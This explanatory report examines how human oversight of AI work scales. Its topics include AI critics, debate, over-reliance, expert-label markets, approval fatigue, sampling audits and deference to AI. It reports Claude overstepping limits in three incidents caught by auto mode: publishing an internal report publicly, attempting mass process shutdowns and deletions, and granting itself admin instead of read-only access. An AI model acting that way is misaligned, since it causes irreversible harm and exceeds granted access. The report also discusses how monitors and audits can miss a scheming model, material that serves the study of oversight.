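The method assumes that a set of examples typical of how AI models agree with the judge will also be typical of how people do. Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, it reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random set, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels replaced 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

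Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, but it was more accurate in only 54% of individual trials, so a developer who uses it once has only a slightly better than even chance of benefiting. The advantage was greatest with very few labels. For the intraclass correlation, Metric Match was more accurate in 64% of trials with five labels but only 48% with 50. The method may also fail if the AI models share a blind spot that people don't have, because their agreement with one another would then be a poor guide to which outputs people should check.

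## How much AI help improves on an unaided reviewer

An AI model can also help a reviewer reach their own verdict, for example by listing possible bugs in a program or finding sources for a claim. Such help can save the reviewer time, or make the verdict more accurate by showing them something they would have missed.

AI help isn't always worth having, even when it makes a reviewer more accurate. If a reviewer is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI alone is right 80% of the time, the project would get better verdicts by using the AI alone. Comparing the aided reviewer with an unaided one is still fairer if the project can't rely on the AI alone, for example because the AI may share the faults of the model under review.

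### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* is an experimental design from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably. They may use any method that involves no help from experts, including anything experts have written.
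2. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing well.
3. Experts check the results and compare them with what the model does under expert supervision.
4. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers change the method and try again.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has learned from much medical research, but also from outdated studies and social media posts. People without medical training try to make it give only sound advice, and clinicians judge the advice at the end.

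The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any human, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded. The aim is to find methods that work the first time, so that people could trust them when there are no experts to check. However, the design can't reveal mistakes that the experts and non-experts share.

Later studies have adapted the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who knows too little about software development to specify or check what they want, and the expert judges how well the final document matches the user's intent. Ye and Benton used a stronger AI model as the expert.

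### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's proposal in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using answer keys in place of the experts. One group of participants answered exam questions from MMLU. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story that would take 15–30 minutes to read. Both groups could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model.

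| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

AI help made people more accurate, and they beat the model's best results by about ten percentage points. On the story questions, it also saved time, since people reached 77% accuracy in a fraction of the time they would have needed to read the story. The exam questions had no time limit and conversations averaged 11 turns, so help probably made those answers slower.

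Participants did well when they asked for things they could check. They had the model quote the relevant passage from the story, then searched for it. On exam questions, they asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the chat in between, which exposed inconsistencies.

The results came from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each but excluded one who did too well alone (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). This was reasonable, because sandwiching needs people who lack the relevant skills. But each excluded person did better alone than the other four did when they used the model and their answers were combined by vote, so a project might gain more from finding a better reviewer than from giving an average one an assistant.

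Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People overseeing a model on questions without known answers wouldn't have that feedback. Even with it, participants were overconfident. When the four people's combined vote on an exam question reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

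### AI critics and their false alarms

A critic is a model that lists possible flaws in an output for the reviewer to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one at OpenAI to criticise short summaries, each covering a particular aspect of a text. Reviewers who saw up to eight of its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than unaided reviewers, in about the same time per summary.

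Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead reviewers. Unaided reviewers found it 27% of the time, and aided reviewers 45%. The writers considered 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 71% of the aided reviewers'. The proportion of false alarms therefore hardly changed, but their number rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary because aided reviewers made more criticisms.

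This help improved accuracy and took little extra time. The unaided reviewer was a fair comparison because the critic's comments were still much less helpful than human-written ones. Saunders and colleagues found evidence of another limit: models could apparently recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain the flaw to a person.

Two years later, the AI critic had become stronger than the human reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and recorded them, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found them. They ranked several critiques, and the rankings supplied the reward for training.

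Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each unaided review but caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT. They made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. CriticGPT's help made their reviews much more thorough, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* reports OpenAI's finding that, overall, aided reviewers did better than unaided ones 60% of the time.

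The main reason to keep the contractor was to reduce false alarms. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent problems and more trivial ones than contractors working alone, and contractors working with CriticGPT fell in between. These pairs found more bugs than contractors alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second reviewers who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques judged 6% to be substantially worse. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported one.

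A pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, found a similar pattern in reviews of research papers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria and rated them more thorough. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues, and 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether reviewers could find errors planted in the papers.

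In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that OpenAI has since started using AI code review on all its internal pull requests and that 80% of reactions to it were positive, but warns that developers may rely on it too much. Bodkin and colleagues, however, find no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. The disagreement may be partly over what counts as scalable oversight, since Trębacz includes code review.

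### When people improve on an AI judge

The best evidence that people can add to a stronger AI judge comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate, and compared their verdicts with careful human labels. The AI judge searched the web before deciding. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the most common verdict.

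The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time, and the crowd workers' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

People improve on an AI judge in this way if its confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong and they are better at judging those cases than it is. They make the results worse when they overrule it on other cases. If the workers had also judged sentences on which the AI was more than about 74% confident, the workers and AI together would have done no better than the AI alone.

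Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences. Only one, showing workers the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not fall (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Using these workers' majority verdicts on the doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

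Practice may explain part of that last gain, because the team collected the aided verdicts later and some of the workers had taken part before. In a still later round, unaided workers brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, with fewer verdicts per sentence. By then, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate.

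The combination was more accurate than having people judge everything, and it took less human work because people judged only 15% of the sentences. It was also more accurate than the AI alone, but took more human work. Workers who had the quotations gave about 15 verdicts an hour. At five or six verdicts for each of the 280 sentences, that is roughly 100 hours of work for 69 more correct answers than the AI gave alone, or about an hour and a half per additional correct answer.

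### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI into a mistake that one would have avoided alone. In the Google DeepMind experiments, workers who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no significant harmful effect. Adding reasons may make a verdict look as if someone has already checked it.

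Accepting the AI's answer can also be a sensible way to save effort, because if the AI is usually right, checking will usually find no errors. But a project needs the reviewer mainly for the cases where the AI is wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, show how an average can hide this problem. They collected verdicts from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one condition, workers saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three workers:

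| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got right (65.3%) | 76% | 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong (34.7%) | 37% | 21% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the number of questions that Sonnet got wrong and the workers got right fell from about 127 to 71 per 1,000. Showing workers Sonnet's alternative answers did little to prevent this. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, workers who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time.

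In another form of help, Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36% to 22%. Both forms of help also made workers worse at recognising unsafe plans. Workers identified 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's parts.

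Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the differences. They also classified questions by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave in separate tests. In those tests, the models could search the web on two of the eight datasets, but the assistants that workers used could not search.

The unaided workers were sometimes right where Sonnet was wrong. A perfect method of choosing between their answers and Sonnet's would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the methods that Shi and colleagues tried mostly failed to identify when to trust the workers. Across 260 set-ups, even the best method for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

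Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also found little benefit from combining human and AI verdicts. GPT-5 mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using crowd workers' answers where its confidence was low raised this to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

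On the questions where GPT-5 mini was least confident, showing workers its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the 37.7% the model scored alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, an uncertain estimate, where it was wrong, so the workers were mostly adopting the model's answers.

Google DeepMind's better result came from a single task, in which the AI judge's confidence was informative and workers saw evidence instead of a verdict. The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues covered many tasks and showed workers the AI's answers. All three studies used crowd workers, and specialists might catch more of an AI's errors. Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence first, or asking reviewers for their own verdict before they see any advice, but have not yet tested either approach on their questions.

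### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a reviewer decides which is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims, which may help a reviewer who could not have found them alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that few people know well. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve after they read advice from a single AI arguing for one answer. They started below the 50% expected from guessing partly because the researchers designed the questions so that about half the participants would begin with a false belief. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before it saw a debate, far more often than people were even after reading one. Debate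 raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently otherwise. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, a one-round debate did not help the workers when the AI's usual verdict was right, or mislead them when it was wrong.

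## Where qualified reviewers run short

AI help, cheaper labels and careful sampling all let qualified reviewers cover more outputs in the same time, but all three still need some of the reviewers' time. Qualified reviewers are scarce when a project needs more hours of review than they will supply at any price the project can pay. A project that runs out of money while qualified people are still available needs a larger budget.

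The hours needed come from the earlier cost formula, leaving out pay and set-up costs. The test compares them with the hours available:

hours available = qualified people × share who accept the pay × hours each can spare

Suppose a project needs 10,000 judgements in a year, each taking as long as a GDPval review. That is about 18,200 hours in total. Suppose also that 10% of qualified people would take part at $100 an hour and 30% at $400, and that each could spare 250 hours a year.

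| | Field with 100,000 qualified people | Field with 200 qualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available at $100 an hour | 2,500,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours available at $400 an hour | 7,500,000 | 15,000 |
| Hours needed | 18,200 | 18,200 |

In the large field, the project can buy all the hours it needs for $1.8 million. In the small field, quadrupling the pay triples the hours reviewers offer, but the project is still 3,200 hours short. Label-saving methods that cut the hours needed by a fifth would end the shortage, but it would return if another project needed the same 200 people. These people also do the field's research, so reviewing takes time away from it.

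### The market for expert labels

In large professions, employers can recruit reviewers quickly if they pay enough. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At $120 an hour, a 109-minute review costs $218, about two and a half times GDPval's estimate. PYMNTS also reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

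One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists and sells their work to AI developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Foody counted more than five million experts in the company's network.

Most of Mercor's income comes from a few AI developers. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91% of this, or $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).

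Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, which would pay for 4.8 million reviews at $86 each, or 1.9 million at $218. Contractors also write tasks and model answers, so they surely completed fewer reviews than that. Even so, a leading developer can clearly afford a great many expert judgements of ordinary professional work.

The size of Mercor's network is a poor guide to how many hours are available. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Those contractors make up 0.6% of the network and receive an average of about $133 a day each, which would buy 80 minutes of work at $100 an hour.

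Pay also varies too much to serve as a measure of expertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, the median rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. The category covers many different jobs, but the two rates seem unlikely to attract equally qualified people.

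A shortage of experts can lead to poor labels rather than unfilled jobs. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's AI data trade, describes a five-million-yuan order (about $740,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the other 95% was padding. The article also mentions experts who lent only their names to projects.

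According to Huxiu, large buyers now check whether each supplier's data improves a model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data is poor. This check works only if the buyer can reliably measure improvement. In fields where buyers can't, padded labels could go unnoticed.

Some of the competition for experts comes from abroad. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some suppliers have started employing experts directly. Huxiu reports that one supplier, Handshake AI, has about 800 on full-time contracts.

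### Where money works slowly

Alignment research has far fewer qualified reviewers than law or medicine. Carlsmith lists data scarcity as a separate reason developers might fail to automate the research, even with AI systems that are capable of the work and aren't scheming. The field is young, so there are few examples of good research to train on and few experts who can give feedback.

Plenty of examples of expert work could make up for a lack of experts. Carlsmith considers training an AI to imitate one excellent researcher so closely that people trust it to act like that researcher on work they cannot check. But even a prolific researcher may have written only a hundred papers, which record little of the thinking behind them. Carlsmith leaves open whether existing data would be enough for this training to work.

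Higher pay could attract people from neighbouring fields, but they would need time to learn the subject. Experienced researchers would have to teach them, which would at first leave fewer hours for review. Carlsmith offers no special remedy for data scarcity except finding a way around it, and warns that the scarcity could be a more fundamental barrier than a lack of money or effort.

Many languages have a similar shortage. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) is about "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text or few language tools. The paradox in its title is that developers can build and scale language models faster than communities can supply people to evaluate them. Judging whether a long answer is fluent, accurate, safe and culturally appropriate takes much more than being able to read the language, and for many languages people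 who can do this are exceptionally scarce.

Few of these languages appear in tests at all:

| Region | Languages | Covered by the tests or datasets Marivate cites |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | fewer than 80 |
| Southeast Asia | about 1,300 | 36 |
| South Asia | about 800 | 29 |
| The Americas | over 1,000 | fewer than 25 |

These figures do not count evaluators, and low coverage may also reflect a lack of funding. Marivate argues that institutions have often asked communities for intensive labelling work without fair pay, recognition or control over the resulting models. So better pay would probably bring in more evaluators. But communities also want a say in how developers use their language, and agreeing on that takes time and trust.

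If a language has ten people who can judge medical advice written in it, and each can spare 250 hours a year, they can make about 1,380 judgements a year at 109 minutes each. Measuring one model's pass rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 judgements, so they could measure one model a year and would have little time left to help train it.

A project can learn little from some tasks, however many experts it hires, because the results take so long to appear. Carlsmith's example is a business strategy, which people can eventually judge by whether it made money. If that takes two years, a developer can try 50 strategies at once, but by the time the results arrive they describe an old model, and a bad year for the economy may have affected all 50. The experts also learn slowly whether their own judgement was any good.

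### How much work needs review

As agents work for longer without interruption, they produce more for people to check. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. If ten engineers each did this and each pull request took half an hour to review, the team would start the day with 15 hours of reviewing. Another engineer in the article has started 2,425 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, since December.

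Both engineers use auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may already have been more productive. But if a team produces 25% more changes and its reviewers work the same hours, the reviewers have 20% less time for each change.

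Many of the AI agents' pull requests get no recorded review, so they never wait in a queue. A project can therefore run short of reviewers without anyone noticing a delay.

People are still closely involved in the leading developers' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received, double the share in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

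These figures describe help given during the work, not checking afterwards. Someone who has steered a change already knows part of it, while a reviewer who receives it finished has to work out all of it. If agents need less steering, experts will spend less time steering, but each review may take longer.

### Approval fatigue

Even when reviewers are available, their attention can run short. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

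Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were harmful. Anthropic points out that users do push back on some things, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to reject a harmless command.

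Users' settings provide better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Anthropic then ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

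| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

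Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on unfamiliar code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own company's database might do better. But they also see many routine requests, and the decline within a session suggests that more requests would make them less careful too.

People did much better in a browser game where they had to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions and found that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, and 7% of players approved everything. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Threats are rare in real work, which probably makes them easier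 to miss, but the game and Anthropic's study differ in too many ways to show how much rarity matters.

A project with limited reviewer attention may therefore benefit more from asking people fewer questions. Auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval only after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

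### What a sample can find

If reviewers cannot read everything, they can check a random sample. When each output has a chance s of being in the sample and b of the outputs are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad output is:

1 − (1 − s)^b

If reviewers never make mistakes, this gives:

| Number of bad outputs | Reviewing 1% | Reviewing 10% | Reviewing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
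| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad output, a project has to review about 3% of its outputs if 100 are bad, 26% if ten are bad and 95% if only one is. Sampling therefore saves very little work when even one error matters, though it saves a lot when errors are common.

Reviewers' mistakes lower these chances. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad outputs they see, s in the formula halves, and a 1% audit finds at least one of 100 bad outputs 39% of the time. If they recognise 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the audit finds at least one 13% of the time.

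Finding one bad output leaves the others in place. If a project has 100 bad outputs, a 1% audit finds one of them on average. The project can use that one to search for the rest if they all have the same cause, but it won't help find the other 99 if each has a different cause.

An auditor also needs a complete record to sample from. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action. At the other organisations, some actions may have no chance of being reviewed.

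### When it is safe to miss a few errors

Sampling is acceptable in what Christiano calls a *low-stakes* setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new labels and retrain the system.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a day and makes the same mistake in 1% of them. A 1% audit has a 63% chance of finding the mistake on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the third. By then the agent has produced about 300 bad outputs, which would cost $15,000 to fix at $50 each. At $86 per review, the audit has cost about $26,000, whereas checking every output for three days would have cost $2.6 million. Once the audit finds the mistake, the developer can retrain the agent to stop the damage from growing.

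If 1% of outputs are bad and a perfect reviewer charges $86 per output, a project spends $8,600 for each bad output it finds. Reviewing every output is therefore worthwhile only if a bad output does more than $8,600 of harm on average.

The formal version of the idea compares the system with a well-aligned one that makes the same decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the goal is to keep the total loss below:

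ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, T is the number of decisions, and k is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from a given one. If ρ is $100, k is 10 and T is one million, the limit is $1 million, or 1% of the $100 million at stake. If slow reviewers raise k to 1,000, the limit rises to the full $100 million, so it guarantees nothing. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems, but Christiano offers only a heuristic argument for neural networks.

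The assumption fails when a single action can do great or irreversible harm. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.
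- When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

A 1% audit would have had a 1% chance of including any given one of these actions, and retraining Claude afterwards could not have made the report secret again. The assumption also fails if an AI system can corrupt its own training data or seize resources before anyone corrects it. A model with harmful goals could also behave well until it had one opportunity worth taking.

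Even when the stakes are low, checking a sample of outputs works only if the reviewers can recognise a bad one. If they can't, retraining the model on their verdicts won't fix the problem, and thousands of small decisions that nobody understands can make things steadily worse.

Many projects produce both high-stakes and low-stakes outputs. If 50 of 10,000 outputs could do irreversible harm, reviewers can check all 50 before use and 1% of the others, about 150 reviews in total. This plan depends on sorting the outputs correctly, because a dangerous output placed in the larger group has only a 1% chance of review.

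### Proof checkers in mathematics

Mathematics can do without most expert checking. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Lean's kernel checks a proof without relying on who wrote it or why, so a mathematician can accept a Lean proof even from an AI system that might be trying to deceive them. Longer proofs take more computer time but don't require more referees. Language models can now write Lean proofs of research-level theorems, so the number of results that people can trust no longer depends on how many specialists are free to read them.

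Proofs in ordinary prose still need a careful reader. OpenAI warned, in describing scientists' early work with GPT-5, that the model sometimes produced proofs that only appeared plausible, and it called expert oversight essential. The proof checker Lean would reject such a proof, but it would not detect an invented citation or a false biological mechanism, both of which OpenAI listed in the same warning.

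Someone also has to check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. An author who used these numbers to define profit as revenue minus costs could prove that no company makes a loss. The proof would be valid even though the definition was wrong. A specialist can often check the definitions and the statement much faster than the whole proof, and Lean can list the axioms the proof relies on.

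Programmers can use the same approach to prove that software meets a written specification, but someone has to write the specification and decide whether it covers what matters. Many claims about AI safety have no agreed formal version. Nobody has defined deception precisely enough for a proof checker to confirm that a model never deceives its users. Carlsmith considers formal methods less central to alignment research than experiments.

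### Commercial demand for better evaluation

Carlsmith's broader reason for optimism is that others besides alignment researchers need better ways to evaluate AI systems' work. These include companies that want AI to design products, plan strategies or look for cancer treatments, and developers who use AI to improve their next models. They lose money if sycophancy or cheating makes the work unreliable, so they have a strong incentive to solve the problem. Some of their solutions should carry over to alignment research.

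The market for expert labels supports this, since AI developers are clearly willing to pay for them. They are also paying for substitutes. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software in which agents can practise. A program can often check whether an agent has completed a task in such a copy, so experts don't have to judge every attempt.

Companies pay first to evaluate the work they want to sell. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that only 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task covered by five or more questions in 29 AI benchmarks. These include 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and library work. A lack of qualified people can't explain that gap, because the United States has millions of nurses and teachers. Mercor sells tests of this kind,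 so it benefits from pointing out what is missing, and its map leaves out private tests.

Carlsmith gives three reasons why commercial demand may not produce adequate checks for alignment research. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so companies may accept weaker checks. Better checks may arrive too late if AI systems are already improving one another rapidly. And methods that work for drug discovery may not help with conceptual alignment research.

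### What still needs a person

Automatic checks reduce expert work, but people still have to decide what to check and find out how often the checks are wrong. These jobs take far fewer hours than reading every output, but they require more judgement, and a mistake in either affects every later verdict.

Actions that can't be undone also need human review. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Approval fatigue is a reason to keep requests for review rare, so that reviewers have time to read them.

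The hardest cases are large, open-ended tasks with little feedback, such as deciding whether to build a more capable model. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that keeping people in charge of these tasks will become increasingly uncompetitive for developers. It discusses "deferring", or letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing safe successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions.

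The post says that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and recommends having more time instead. It also describes partial deference, in which people keep the tasks that AI systems are not yet ready for, such as strategy. Under its proposal, people would keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth, even after full deference.

It tentatively estimates an over 90% chance that the AI systems would then manage the risks successfully, with perhaps a month's lead over competitors, provided that the first systems to take over are good enough. To decide whether they are, qualified reviewers would have to judge how well the systems do on work that is extremely hard to check, and few people can do that.
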